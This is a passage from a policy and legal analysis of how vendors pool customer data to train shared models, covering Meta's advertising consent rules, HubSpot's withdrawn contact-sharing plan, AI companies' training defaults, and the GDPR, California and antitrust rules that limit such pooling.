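Meta had already begun offering Europeans a choice between paying for a subscription and accepting personalised ads. In April 2025 the European Commission fined it €200 million because people who refused personalised ads had no equivalent service that used less of their data. Meta had by then introduced a version with less personalised ads. In December 2025 the Commission announced that Meta would offer a new choice from January 2026, between sharing all their data for fully personalised ads and sharing less for more limited personalisation. The Commission's focus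 on an equivalent service fits Sellitto's finding that users gain when they give up less by opting out.

Neither the German order nor the Digital Markets Act requires Meta to keep different advertisers' data separate. If a user agrees, Meta can train on reports from every shop and sell the results to all of them. If the user refuses, the shared model loses only a few of its billions of examples. The much greater loss is in Meta's ability to predict what that person will buy. Meta may therefore resist consent rules more because of the value of each person's history than because of what the model learns about everyone else.

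Ribera Martínez (2026), in *Computational Presumptions Applied to AI Markets*, argues that bans on combining data across services would undermine AI products that learn from use, and that regulators should instead accept privacy-protecting techniques that meet measurable standards. The argument is somewhat persuasive for shared models, but calling the EU rule a ban overstates it, because users can consent to having their data combined.

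Where the EU's consent rule doesn't apply, platforms can put advertisers' data to new uses. Meta has started to use businesses' reports of what people do outside its platforms to personalise feeds and AI responses as well as ads, according to EMARKETER's *Meta expands use of off-site data to personalize feeds*. It is also removing a setting that let people disconnect this activity, though another setting lets them refuse the new uses. Someone who bought shoes before the change had little reason to expect that the purchase would influence a chatbot's answers.

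### Data clean rooms

A data clean room lets two companies match their records without showing them to each other. Suppose the bookshop advertises in a newspaper's app and wants to know whether the ads work. The bookshop loads its list of 20,000 customers, and the newspaper loads its list of 100,000 readers who saw the ad. The software uses the same formula to turn the email addresses on both lists into codes, finds 3,000 people who appear on both, and reports that 240 of them bought the advertised book.

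The clean room satisfies an isolation limit that bans disclosure, as long as its software strictly limits which queries it answers. If the bookshop removed one customer from its list and ran the query again, a drop from 3,000 matches to 2,999 would reveal that this customer reads the newspaper. Operators usually block queries about small groups, and some add random noise to the answers, a technique called differential privacy.

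A clean room does not satisfy a ban on using one company's data to benefit another, because it is meant to let each company gain from the other's data. It does not satisfy a purpose limit either, unless that limit already allows the match. A customer who gave an email address to receive a parcel has not agreed to have it compared with a newspaper's list of readers. A deletion requirement is easier to meet, since each company keeps its own records and can erase them. But if the companies used the match to train a model or build a list of similar people, erasing the records does not undo that.

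FTC staff warned in November 2024 that clean rooms do not make data use private by themselves and do not exempt a company from its legal duties. Clean rooms also cannot fully replace the pooled data a platform learns from. Matching one bookshop's data with one newspaper's measures a single campaign, while Meta's models learn from the campaigns of all its advertisers.

### What small advertisers gain

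The best argument for pooling in advertising is that most businesses have too little data of their own. Meta recommends optimizing a campaign for purchases only if it will bring at least 50 a week. More than 60% of the campaigns in the experiment's original sample of 187,922 were probably below that level. A shoe shop with ten sales a week cannot learn much from them about who its buyers are, but it can use a model trained on data from thousands of other shops.

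The Becker Friedman Institute, an economics centre at the University of Chicago, gives the example of two people whom Facebook classifies as similar. If one buys a pair of shoes, the other sees an ad for them. This is especially useful to sellers of niche products, which would otherwise find it hard to compete with mass-produced ones. A large chain can afford to advertise to everybody, but a shop that sells only children's climbing shoes needs to find the few parents who want them.

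Small advertisers lost more customers per dollar than large ones, so Wernerfelt and colleagues conclude that limits on off-site data hurt small advertisers more and could make product markets more concentrated. But small advertisers also won far more customers per dollar initially, and their costs rose by a smaller percentage (28%, compared with 39% for large advertisers). Wernerfelt and colleagues prefer the absolute figures, partly because the percentages are sensitive to small changes in either median. A small firm that depends on online ads may still suffer more from the 28% rise than a chain with many shops suffers from the 39% rise.

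Advertisers may not keep the gains from pooling. If better predictions raise the value of an ad space from 2p to 8p for two similar shoe shops, they will bid against each other until the price is close to 8p. Each sale then costs them about £20 in advertising, as it did before, and Meta takes the gain. The climbing-shoe shop does better because few others want to reach the same parents, so it pays only a little more than the next bidder would.

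Small advertisers may also come to need less help from other advertisers' data. Meta reports that its models now use the content of ads, such as their text and images, and that this is especially useful for new advertisers with little history. A model still has to learn from sales data which ads appeal to which people, but it may not need data from a new advertiser's closest rivals.

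## Business software and AI model providers

Advertisers tolerate Meta's learning pool partly because no advertiser receives another's customer list. In July 2026 HubSpot, the marketing and sales software company, proposed a pool that could have given one customer's contacts to another customer's sales team. It withdrew the plan four days later.

HubSpot's main product is a customer relationship management (CRM) system, a database in which a company keeps the names, jobs and email addresses of the people it sells to or hopes to sell to. These people are the data subjects.

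### The contact dataset HubSpot withdrew

On 1 July HubSpot published new terms for Contact Discovery, a feature due on 4 August that would help sales teams find people they had no record of. Contact lists go out of date as people change jobs, and HubSpot planned to keep a shared dataset current with details from its customers' accounts. According to PPC Land (2026), the company promised that "everyone who participates gets more accurate data back in return", which is an unusually plain description of a cross-customer network effect for a vendor.

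The dataset would include each contact's name, job title, employer and work email address, along with signals about whether emails sent through HubSpot reached that address. HubSpot said it would leave out notes, deals, call recordings and custom fields, and would not read or share the contents of emails.

This is a lookup pool, because details from one customer's records would appear in another customer's account. Suppose eleven HubSpot customers have the same purchasing manager in their databases, and the manager moves to a new employer. Ten check their records once a year, and the eleventh checks once a month. On their own, the ten would learn of the move after an average of six months, and the eleventh after about 15 days. If the first to notice updates the record for everybody, they all learn of it after an average of about 12 days.

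The ten careless customers gain nearly six months. The careful one gains three days, although it would be the first to notice about two-thirds of the time.

The angriest objections came from customers like the eleventh. *HubSpot screwed up. But then they backtracked and apologized* (2026) reproduces a post by Saarika Chotai, who is responsible for growth at several companies. Chotai wrote that they spend thousands of dollars a year on software and on staff who check contact details, and asked whether they were now paying to build a database for HubSpot. *We Made a Mistake* (Fisher, 2026) quotes Caitlin Bigelow, a marketing chief who left HubSpot after 15 years because it would pass customers' data to their competitors by default. Bigelow also expected people to get more spam from companies they had never agreed to hear from. Few of the other published complaints mentioned the people in the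 databases.

HubSpot included customers in its data sharing by default if they used its enrichment tools, which fill in missing details in contact records. CXM's *HubSpot’s Controversial New Customer Data Sharing Deal Didn’t Survive the Week* (2026) lists three settings, covering enrichment, AI model training and the tracking code that records visits to a customer's website. Switching off one left the other two on. HubSpot told customers who did not want to share data to opt out of model training and stop using enrichment. This worked as a reciprocity rule, because a customer that kept its contacts out of the pool lost the benefit of everyone else's.

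The settings confused customers who tried to use them. One posted six questions on HubSpot's forum, including whether switching off model training alone would stop the sharing and whether opting out would affect data already in the pool. PPC Land reports that a moderator marked the questions as solved only because HubSpot had withdrawn the terms.

On 5 July Duncan Lennox, HubSpot's chief product and technology officer, apologised and promised that any future enrichment feature built on customer data would be "fully and transparently opt-in". He also wrote that HubSpot had always intended enrichment to be opt-in, which is hard to reconcile with a notice explaining how to opt out. HubSpot may have counted switching on enrichment as opting in, but a customer that switched it on to complete its own records had not obviously agreed to let its data be used to complete a competitor's records.

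### What HubSpot kept

HubSpot already had a smaller version of the pool. Under the terms in place in February (HubSpot, 2026), customers that used enrichment agreed that the company could copy the contact data they submitted into its "commercial dataset" and treat it as HubSpot's own content. HubSpot uses that dataset to fill in other customers' records. The July plan would have added email signals to the dataset and let sales teams use it to find new people.

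Withdrawing the July plan did not by itself end the older arrangement. Fisher reports that after the apology, one customer asked whether HubSpot was still collecting work emails from one account to enrich others. The February wording suggests that it could. HubSpot's help pages list more fields than the July announcement did, including a contact's seniority, location and professional profile link.

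HubSpot also kept its learning pool. ConductAtlas (2026) found the clause on AI model training still in HubSpot's terms on 9 July, and a revision on 27 August moved it into its own section. ConductAtlas notes that customers can opt out and still use HubSpot's AI features, so this pool has no reciprocity rule. HubSpot says this training never exposes one customer's data to another, but it forbids outside developers from training shared models on the same records.

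The customers therefore stopped a pool that would have disclosed their data and kept one that benefits other customers without disclosing it. Many may not mind the second kind. A salesperson can easily picture a rival emailing a hard-won contact, but no one, including the company itself, can see how one company's records affect a model.

Some of the July changes outlasted the plan. Lennox's apology did not mention a passage about tracking whether people open and click on emails, which HubSpot had added to its privacy policy on 1 July. HubSpot removed the passage on 27 August and added a form for people who want to leave its commercial dataset, according to ConductAtlas' *HubSpot Privacy Policy* (2026). The removal does not prove that HubSpot has stopped collecting this data, although the machine-written summary there concludes that HubSpot will no longer do so. On its help pages, HubSpot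 tells customers who don't want their data used to judge which email addresses work to switch off model training, a setting where few people would look for that choice.

One customer complained on the forum that the enrichment setting had twice switched itself back on, and asked whether HubSpot would delete the data it had collected while the setting was on. Lynton's *HubSpot's Data Sharing Reversal Proves You Don't Own Your Data* (2026) reports that Lennox did not answer. Lynton sells an alternative to rented CRM systems, and one complaint is not enough to tell whether other accounts had the same fault. The setting could have switched back on because of pressure to pool customer data or because of an ordinary bug.

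HubSpot still has commercial reasons for the plan. CXM points out that basic contact data has become cheap and some vendors now give it away, so a dataset that improves as customers use it is one of the few advantages HubSpot could keep. Lynton quotes Lennox as saying the company would find the right approach "before relaunching Contact Discovery". An opt-in version will be much less useful if few customers join, because a lookup pool depends on coverage. In that case, HubSpot will have to offer customers something for joining or look for another way to get the data.

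### Which plans feed the training data

Companies that sell AI models mostly pool data from individuals and keep business customers' data separate. The table shows this pattern and also covers two business software companies, HubSpot and Atlassian. Atlassian makes the task tracker Jira and the document system Confluence. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, is a site where programmers store code, and Copilot is its AI coding assistant.

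| Vendor | Data it trains on unless the customer acts | Data it leaves out by default | What an opt-out reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chats and coding sessions on Claude Free, Pro and Max | Claude for Work, Government and Education, and use through the API | Future training. Storage falls from five years to 30 days. Flagged chats and feedback are exceptions. |
| GitHub | Prompts, suggestions and code snippets on Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+ | Copilot Business and Enterprise, and code in repositories that enterprises own | Use of this data for training. All features stay available. |
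| OpenAI, Google and Microsoft | Chats with their consumer chatbots | Business services | Training on later chats |
| Atlassian, from 17 August 2026 | Metadata on every plan, and content on Free and Standard | Content on Premium and Enterprise, and everything from government customers | Content on any plan. Only Enterprise customers can withhold metadata. |
| HubSpot | Customer data, on business accounts | None by plan | Model training. AI features stay available. |

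The consumer defaults for OpenAI, Google and Microsoft match what King and Saade found when they surveyed six chatbot developers. GitHub later followed the same pattern, announcing on 25 March 2026 that it would start training on individual users' Copilot data on 24 April. It justified this partly by saying that the approach "aligns with established industry practices".

GitHub doesn't train on private repositories "at rest", meaning the stored files. But when a programmer uses Copilot in a private repository, GitHub can train on the code Copilot reads around the cursor unless the programmer opts out. GitHub can also share this data with Microsoft, but not with outside model providers. Under GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), anyone who had already opted out of an older setting for product improvement stays opted out.

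### Anthropic's change of August 2025

Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, used to train on consumers' chats only if they had switched this on. On 28 August 2025 it announced new terms for its Free, Pro and Max plans, including when people used its coding tool, Claude Code, through them. New users would choose at sign-up whether to allow training. Existing users would see a pop-up window and had until 28 September, later extended to 8 October, to accept the terms and decide. After that, they had to choose before they could keep using Claude.

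Anthropic keeps new and resumed chats for five years if the user allows training, and for 30 days if not. Old chats stay out of training unless the user resumes them. Users can change the setting at any time. If they delete a chat, Anthropic will not use it in future training, but this does not apply to models it has already trained.

A single setting thus controls both a purpose limit and a deletion limit. Someone who is willing to let Anthropic train Claude on their chats but wants the chats erased after 30 days has to delete them by hand.

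Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) describes the change as giving users "the choice to allow their data to be used". Wheeler (2025), writing for Open Terms Archive, which records changes to online services' terms, calls it a move from opt-in to opt-out in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*. Goldfarb's *Updates to Anthropic’s Claude AI Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, also says that Anthropic may train on the data by default unless users opt out. *Claude privacy*, by the privacy software company Anonyome, instead calls the training opt-in because users have to make a choice.

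Anthropic put the question in front of every user, which made it much more visible than a switch in a settings menu, but it also changed the default. Before August 2025, chats stayed out of training if the user did nothing, whereas clicking through the new window without changing anything allowed their use. "Opt-out" describes that change better, though it understates how visible the question was. The announcement doesn't give the number of people who refused, so nobody outside the company can compare them with the people who ignored cookie banners in Farronato and colleagues' experiment.

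Anthropic's stated reason was that the data would lead to "better models for all users", which is a claim about a cross-customer network effect. It adopted much the same default as its main competitors, but later than they did. Structural pressure would produce this result, though Anthropic could also have decided independently that its old default was too cautious.

### Why businesses stay out of the pool

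Whether Anthropic trains on work done in Claude Code depends on how the programmer accesses it. A programmer who signs in with a Max account, an individual plan, supplies training data unless they opt out. If the same programmer works on the same files through the API, Anthropic doesn't train on the work.

The code is equally informative in both cases, so the split can't be because business data is useless for training. GitHub first trained on data from Microsoft employees, and reports that programmers then accepted more of Copilot's suggestions in several languages. So Copilot can learn from work done inside a large company, much as Cursor's Tab learns from the suggestions its users accept or reject.

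Vendors may not need business data once they have enough data from individuals. Marlow gained little from a second million records. Similarly, a vendor with millions of individual users can promise to keep its business customers' data out of the shared model without making the model much worse.

Bargaining power explains some of the pattern, most clearly at Atlassian. The company already analysed each customer's data to improve that customer's own service. Under the terms it announced, from 17 August 2026 it would also use the data to improve its products for all customers, which turns within-user learning into across-user learning. How much of this a customer can refuse depends on its plan.

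Atlassian's *Data contribution FAQs* divide the data into two kinds. In-app data is what people write, such as page titles, page text and comments on tasks. Metadata includes numbers describing that content, such as the complexity of a page, and phrases that many customers use when they search or talk to Atlassian's chatbot, such as "vacation policy". Atlassian says it strips out identifying details, combines data from many customers, and leaves out rare phrases that might be unique to one. Leaving out those phrases does little to make the pooled data less useful, since a phrase that only one customer uses seldom helps the others.

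Any customer can withhold its content, but only an Enterprise customer can withhold its metadata. If an Enterprise customer moves to a cheaper plan, metadata sharing resumes after 30 days' notice. Honicon, which has criticised the policy on its blog, points out that a small law firm on the Standard plan may hold more sensitive files than a large corporation on Enterprise, and has to act to protect them. This is roughly what one would expect if a vendor sells data isolation to its largest customers and pools everyone else's data.

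Anthropic seems to decide whose data to isolate by the type of contract, not by payment alone. A hobbyist who spends a few dollars on the API gets isolation by default, while a Max subscriber does not. A company deciding whether to build a product on Claude will probably read the contract first and can choose another model if it dislikes the terms, so all API customers get a promise of isolation, though most never had to ask for it.

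Businesses have a stronger reason than most individuals to refuse AI training on their data, because their code, contracts and client files often include other people's secrets, which they may have promised to protect. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* approves only the university's own Business and Enterprise licences for work on its code. Staff may use a personal plan only if they switch off AI training and get written approval first. If GitHub trained on Business accounts, it would probably lose customers like the university.

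But individuals also handle confidential material, such as a freelancer's client code or a patient's test results. They get less protection because nobody checks the terms for them, so the explanation is again bargaining power.

Legal duties explain the clearest exclusions. Atlassian leaves out government customers, some financial firms, and organisations that must comply with HIPAA, the American health privacy law. A vendor that processes data on a business's instructions also has less freedom to use it for its own purposes. But the law doesn't explain why Atlassian treats Enterprise and Standard customers in the same industry differently, since both are businesses with the same obligations.

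Confidentiality and bargaining power together probably explain most of the limits on using business customers' data for AI. A business has secrets to protect, and its lawyer, procurement department and large bill give its objections weight. HubSpot fits this explanation less well, because its customers are businesses and it trains on their data by default. But many of them are small, and the people who choose a CRM system more often work in sales than in security.

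### Keeping chats to catch abuse

Vendors may still look at a user's chats after the user opts out of training, and may keep some of them for more than 30 days. They also store data to find people who use AI for fraud, hacking and other harm. Wheeler notes that Anthropic may still process chats that it has flagged for safety review or that users report as feedback. Anonyome says Anthropic may keep flagged chats for up to two years. ConductAtlas reads Anthropic's policy as also letting the company train models on flagged chats and feedback, even if the user has opted out.

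Anthropic has good reasons to keep data from abusive accounts. If it bans an account that was writing scam messages and the scammer opens another, it can recognise the same script only if it has kept a copy. It can also train filters on the scam, which creates another learning pool that protects people the scammer would have targeted through other accounts, many of whom have never used Claude.

Anthropic used the same argument for the August 2025 change, saying that more data would help its systems detect harmful content and flag fewer harmless chats. The second claim is plausible, since a filter needs examples of ordinary conversation to learn what not to flag. But Anthropic already checks the chats of people who refuse training, keeping most of them for only 30 days and flagged ones for longer. Abuse detection can therefore explain why it keeps flagged chats, but not, on its own, why it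 keeps other chats for five years when users allow training.

A narrower purpose limit could let a vendor train filters on flagged chats but forbid it to train the general model on them. Customers would have to trust the vendor to respect the distinction, because both uses happen inside the same company.

Business data still needs safety checks, so it may not be deleted immediately even if it is excluded from training. It can also be hard to find out how long a provider keeps the data. The company blog MPG One says that Anthropic's pages give different retention periods for data sent through the API, though they consistently state that Anthropic doesn't train on this data without permission.

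### Which changes last

Other business software companies had retreated before HubSpot. TNW's *HubSpot tried to feed its AI with customer data* compares HubSpot's experience with the anger Zoom faced in 2023 and Slack in 2024.

In August 2023, customers noticed that Zoom had revised its terms in a way that seemed to let it train AI on their meetings. Zoom first promised not to do so without consent, then within days promised not to train AI on calls, chats or shared files at all.

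In May 2024 customers of Slack, a workplace messaging service owned by Salesforce, found that Slack used their data to train the models behind search and recommendations, such as which channel to join. To opt out, a company's workspace administrator had to email Slack. Slack rewrote its explanation to make clear that it didn't train generative AI models on customers' messages, but customers still had to opt out if they didn't want their data used to train the other models.

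Salesforce had a similar dispute in 2026. Martin (2026), in *HubSpot Backtracks After AI Data Sharing Controversy*, reports that Salesforce added a visible switch for a data-sharing setting that customers could previously change only by calling support. Customers found the switch already on and accused Salesforce of taking their data, although some had been sharing it for years under their service agreements. Martin concludes that Salesforce had done nothing wrong. The episode shows that a default can last for years when customers never see it, and other vendors may conclude that disclosing an old default is risky.

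These cases suggest which conditions matter, but they are too few to support firm rules, and they leave out companies whose changes nobody noticed.

Customers object most effectively when they can picture the harm. HubSpot customers' contacts would have gone to rivals, and Zoom's customers imagined recordings of their private meetings inside a model. Slack's channel recommendations were harder to object to once the company had explained them. The distinction between lookup pools and learning pools doesn't predict every outcome, because Zoom gave up a learning pool. Zoom may have lost little by doing so, since a meeting software company can build AI features on other developers' models.

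The length of the notice mattered less than one might expect. HubSpot gave customers 34 days' notice before Contact Discovery was due to start, but they forced a withdrawal after four. GitHub gave its users 30 days, and Atlassian promised to make its settings available by 19 May, about three months before the change.

A vendor can also drop a feature more easily before anyone has used it. No customer had used Contact Discovery, so nobody complained when it was withdrawn. Withdrawing is harder once a model has learned from customers' data and people rely on it. Atlassian has promised to retrain its models if a customer opts out, according to The Stack's *Atlassian to train AI on data from all but its top-paying users*, which would make its opt-out go further than most. The promise doesn't help Standard customers with their metadata, because they cannot withhold it.

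TNW suggests that HubSpot gave in because businesses can now rebuild their software cheaply with AI tools, so big vendors "have less room to dictate terms". That may be true in the long run, but probably few customers could have moved in four days, although Bigelow's company switched that week and others said they might. HubSpot was probably more worried about losing renewals and new customers, and about its reputation, which was built on marketing by permission.

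The available alternatives matter as well as the difficulty of switching. A HubSpot customer that disliked the plan could find a CRM vendor without a shared contact pool. Someone who dislikes a consumer chatbot training on their conversations by default will find the same default at most other large developers, so leaving achieves little, and changing the setting is easier. Individual chatbot users also pay little or nothing, and few of them know one another. HubSpot's customers included sales and marketing people who were used to writing for an audience on LinkedIn, and its co-founder replied to some of them personally.

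## What privacy and competition law does about pooled data

HubSpot's customers could make the company back down because they had contracts, money and an audience. The people in their contact lists had none of these, and neither do Marlow's shoppers. A data limit protects these people only if a law backs it and someone enforces that law.

### One payment under the GDPR

The GDPR limits the purposes for which personal data may be used, but no article forbids a vendor to use one customer's data to benefit another. The rules for processors come close. Under Article 28, a processor may handle personal data only on the controller's documented instructions and must delete or return the data when the service ends. A processor that sets its own purposes becomes a controller for that processing and must justify it.

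Suppose a shopper buys a novel by card and Marlow screens the payment. Marlow is then the bookshop's data processor, and the bookshop is responsible for the screening.

Marlow then copies the payment into the training data for the model that serves all 100 shops. Marlow decides what to train and who can use the result, so it is probably the controller for that step. If the contract doesn't allow the copying, Marlow has broken Article 28.

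Even with an improvement licence in the contract, the bookshop cannot sign away its shoppers' rights. It must consider whether the new purpose is compatible with the original one, given how closely the two are linked, what shoppers would expect and how the reuse could affect them. In 2022 the CNIL, France's privacy regulator, advised that a customer must make this assessment for each reuse and cannot give its vendor blanket permission. Improving the fraud service would probably pass, but selling advertisers a list of people who buy novels would not.

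Marlow also needs a legal ground of its own. It never meets the shoppers, so it can't easily ask for their consent. It would have to rely on legitimate interest, which lets a company process data without consent if people's rights do not outweigh its reasons. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), from the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national regulators, applies a three-step test to AI models:

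1. The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real. "Detecting stolen cards at subscribing shops" should qualify, while "developing future products" may be too speculative.
2. The processing must be necessary, with no less intrusive way to achieve the same thing. By the invented formula, half of Marlow's million records would give an error of 2.28% instead of 2.20%, or about eight more mistakes a year at each shop. A regulator could reasonably ask whether that justifies keeping the other half.
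3. The shoppers' interests must not override Marlow's. Most of them have never heard of the company and wouldn't expect it to learn from their purchases. Marlow could improve its position by letting people object before it starts.

Regulators can enforce these rules through the customer, as a Danish case shows. In January 2024 Denmark's data protection authority told 53 municipalities whose schools used Google products that they had no legal basis for passing pupils' data to Google to improve those products. The authority did not have to decide how much the data improved the products. The municipalities then arranged for the disclosures to stop.

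The GDPR protects people, not businesses, so it doesn't help the bookshop if the shared model learns its sales patterns. The bookshop has to rely instead on its contract, trade secret law and, in some cases, the EU Data Act's rules on unfair terms.

### What a vendor can learn in California

California gives vendors more freedom. Service providers, including email marketing companies, may learn from one client's data but may not use it to work for another client. The regulation reproduced in Prighter's *Service Providers and Contractors* allows this learning even if the contract doesn't mention it. A delivery company, for example, can learn from all its clients' parcels which addresses are faulty, but it cannot compile one client's addresses to send advertisements for another.

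Marlow's shared model would be allowed because it resembles the faulty-address example. But if Marlow scores a payment at the shoe shop by looking up what the same card did at the bookshop, it is using the bookshop's record to serve the shoe shop. The improvement rule alone would not permit that, but the exception for detecting fraud does.

| What Marlow does | GDPR | California |
|---|---|---|
| Screens the bookshop's payments | Allowed on the bookshop's instructions | Allowed under the contract |
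| Trains the shared fraud model | Needs the bookshop's permission and Marlow's own legal ground | Allowed even if the contract is silent |
| Uses a card's history at one shop to score it at another | Same conditions, but harder to justify because it affects an identifiable shopper | Allowed under the fraud exception |
| Sells advertisers a list of book buyers | Almost certainly needs the shoppers' consent | Not allowed for a service provider |

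An early draft of the CCPA regulations was stricter and would have let providers combine different clients' data only for security and fraud prevention. *Proposed CCPA Regulations from California Attorney General*, a note by the law firm Crowell & Moring, warned that this limit would matter to providers that used clients' data for machine learning. The final version lets providers learn from clients' data for other purposes too.

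If a vendor's contract with a shop doesn't meet California's requirements, the vendor loses its status as a service provider. The shop's disclosure of customer data to the vendor may then count as a sale, which shoppers can refuse. But the law mainly covers companies that have annual revenue above about $26 million or trade in the data of at least 100,000 Californians, so a bookshop with 10,000 payments a year probably falls outside it.

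California has begun to enforce its purpose limit. In July 2025 the health website Healthline agreed to pay $1.55 million after the state's attorney general accused it of giving advertisers data that hinted at readers' illnesses. That case concerned passing data on, and it left open how far a vendor can go in learning from its clients' records.

### Erasure requests and trained models

Under Article 17 of the GDPR, people can have their data erased if, for example, the company no longer needs it, they have withdrawn their consent, or the company had no right to process it. Marlow can erase a payment record in seconds, but whether the shopper can also demand a change to the model depends on whether the model itself contains personal data.

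According to the EDPB, a trained model is not necessarily anonymous just because it holds parameters instead of records. A model counts as anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, it is very unlikely that anyone could extract that person's data from the parameters or obtain it by querying the model, even by accident. Regulators should consider any method that somebody is reasonably likely to use, taking into account its cost, the technology available and the possibility that the model leaks.

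Some models, such as one tuned on recordings of a person to imitate their voice, fail the test because of what they are built to do. Marlow's model returns only a score, so it should be less likely to fail. But it could still have memorised that one customer places a £9,000 order every December, and an attacker could discover this by trying thousands of invented payments until one got an unusually good score. Exposing one customer among a million would be enough to fail the test.

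The GDPR applies to a model that is not anonymous, as it does to the records. If a company trained a model on data it had no right to use, a regulator can order it to erase the unlawful part of the dataset, the whole dataset or the model itself. The EDPB wants regulators to weigh the seriousness of the breach, the amount of data and the cost, and to consider whether retraining would be enough.

If the model is anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to its use, and the EDPB says the unlawful collection should not affect what the company does with the model afterwards. A vendor could therefore unlawfully pool records, train an anonymous model on them, delete the records and keep the extra accuracy. Regulators could still fine it for the training or order other remedies, but only on the basis of the earlier breach.

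The opinion is guidance for regulators, who have little experience applying it to model deletion. Ireland's regulator asked for it in September 2024, soon after going to court over X's use of Europeans' posts to train its chatbot, Grok. X agreed to stop using the disputed posts, so no judge had to decide what should happen to a model already trained on them. Europe's best-known deletion orders, against Clearview, concerned photographs and face measurements.

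### Everalbum and Rite Aid

American regulators have gone further, even though the United States has no general federal privacy law. The FTC relies on its power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices.

Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC accused it of breaking its promise to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts, and of using customers' photos to build face recognition that it sold to businesses. In a 2021 settlement, the company agreed to delete the photos, the face measurements it had made without consent, and the models it had developed with them. It also had to confirm the deletion under penalty of perjury.

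The order against Everalbum covered what the company had gained from the data as well as the data itself, which matters if that gain is a vendor's incentive to pool data. But the order may have had little effect on Everalbum. By then the company had renamed itself Paravision and closed its Ever app, and it said its latest face recognition model used no photos from the app.

In the Rite Aid case, the FTC acted against a customer of face recognition vendors. From 2012 to 2020, the pharmacy chain used the vendors' technology in hundreds of its stores to look for people whom staff had previously suspected of crimes. According to the FTC, the system produced thousands of false matches, and employees followed, searched or publicly accused innocent shoppers. The December 2023 settlement banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years and required it to delete the images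 and any models built from them. Rite Aid also had to tell outside companies to delete them. A vendor that pools images from several chains could therefore receive a deletion demand because of one customer's misconduct.

Both companies settled, so neither case shows whether a court would order model deletion if a company fought it. Use of the remedy also depends on who runs the FTC, and the agency may now be moving away from it.

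### RealPage and the age of training data

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US Justice Department sued the company in August 2024, alleging that landlords who should have been competing gave RealPage private data about their rents and occupancy, which the software used to set prices for all of them.

Suppose a landlord is advertising empty flats at $2,000 a month. On its own, it might cut the rent to $1,900 because it doesn't know whether the building across the road also has empty flats. Software with data showing that the other building is full can recommend keeping the rent at $2,000. The other customer's data makes the software more useful to the landlord, but each tenant pays $1,200 a year more, so in this market the cross-customer network effect itself harms tenants.

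The Justice Department also alleged that RealPage's hold on this data helped it monopolise the market, because a competitor that refused to use private data could not offer landlords the same thing. RealPage denied wrongdoing and admitted none in the settlement that the department proposed in November 2025. The terms included no fine but put several limits on the pool:

- When it recommends a rent, the software may not use other landlords' private data.
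- RealPage may train its models on private data only if the data is at least 12 months old.
- The models may not work out local effects below the level of a whole state.
- RealPage must remove or redesign features that discouraged price cuts or brought competitors' prices into line, and accept a court-appointed monitor.

The first rule is an isolation limit. The second lets RealPage keep training on pooled data, but only if the data is old. A model trained on old rents can learn that demand rises in May, but not what neighbouring landlords are charging this week.

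This is the reverse of a deletion limit, which removes old records and leaves new ones. A vendor subject to both could have no data to train on. For example, if Marlow had to delete payments after 12 months and could train only on payments older than that, its training set would always be empty.

American antitrust agencies once gave similar assurance to companies that shared information. Their health care guidance treated some exchanges as safe if the data was more than three months old and combined figures from at least five providers. The Justice Department withdrew that guidance in 2023, partly because modern software can learn a lot from old or aggregated data. By that reasoning, RealPage may keep some of the benefit of pooled data even under its 12-month limit.

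A New York law that took effect in December 2025 bars landlords from using software that collects rents or lease information from several owners and recommends prices. California's rule, in force since January 2026, covers pricing software in every industry, but only when the software is part of an unlawful agreement or when someone coerces a business into following its recommendations.

### When competition policy wants data shared

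In other markets, competition authorities want more pooling. A federal judge ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally protected its monopoly in search, and in September 2025 ordered it to give qualified competitors part of its search index and some data on how people use its search results. Google appealed. The EU's Digital Markets Act also requires Google to offer rivals search data, with personal data anonymised.

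Anonymising this data takes away much of its value. The Cliqz experiment found that more data helps most with rare searches. These searches are also the most likely to identify someone, because few people type their own street together with the name of their illness. If Google leaves them out, it protects its users but gives competitors mainly the popular searches, where they need the least help. If it includes them, other companies receive private questions that people entrusted only to Google.

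Privacy rules can also favour large companies by restricting data sharing between companies more than within one. A firm that owns a search engine, a video site and an advertising business can combine their records after asking its users once. To do the same, three small firms that each ran one of these businesses would need contracts with one another and a justification for each transfer.

Privacy and competition law conflict less over data pooled to detect fraud. Competition authorities have no obvious reason to object if 100 shops train a shared model to recognise stolen cards, as long as no shop can use it to work out a competitor's sales or prices. The shoppers' objections remain, because they concern who holds their records and for what purpose.

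### The Digital Omnibus in late 2026

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus. A new Article 88c would have confirmed that companies can rely on legitimate interest to develop and run AI. The Commission also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, so that some data with names replaced by codes would fall outside the law.

EU governments argued about this for most of 2026. They opposed the new definition from early on, and in a draft of 15 April they also rejected Article 88c, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. Tar and Newman (2026) report in *AI systems may rely on ‘legitimate interest,’ EU simplification package draft says* that a draft of 21 May restored the clause.

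The governments agreed their position on 21 October. It keeps the existing definition of personal data, as White reports, and adds standards for replacing names with codes. Rudl (2026) explains in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that companies with a legitimate interest could train AI on personal data without replacing names with codes, and that people would keep a right to object. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position.

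Parliament still has to settle its own position, which Rudl expects it to do in February 2027. Its members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. Existing rules apply in full until the two sides agree on a final text, as *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), an overview by the law firm NautaDutilh, notes. A separate act that delays parts of the EU's AI Act moved faster.

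Campaigners see a major loss of protection. noyb's *AI* (2026), from the group led by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, calls the change "digital expropriation" and argues that the added safeguards are empty because the rights they offer would apply anyway. It says AI companies could use almost anything they have collected over decades, including data about people who have never been their customers. In March, EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), from a network of digital rights groups, had already called on Parliament and governments to reject the whole proposal.

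Supporters want certainty. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), published on Truth on the Market, a blog generally sceptical of regulation, argues that lawmakers need to settle questions the EDPB deliberately left open. It also warns that the regulators who read the GDPR broadly may read any new exemption narrowly.

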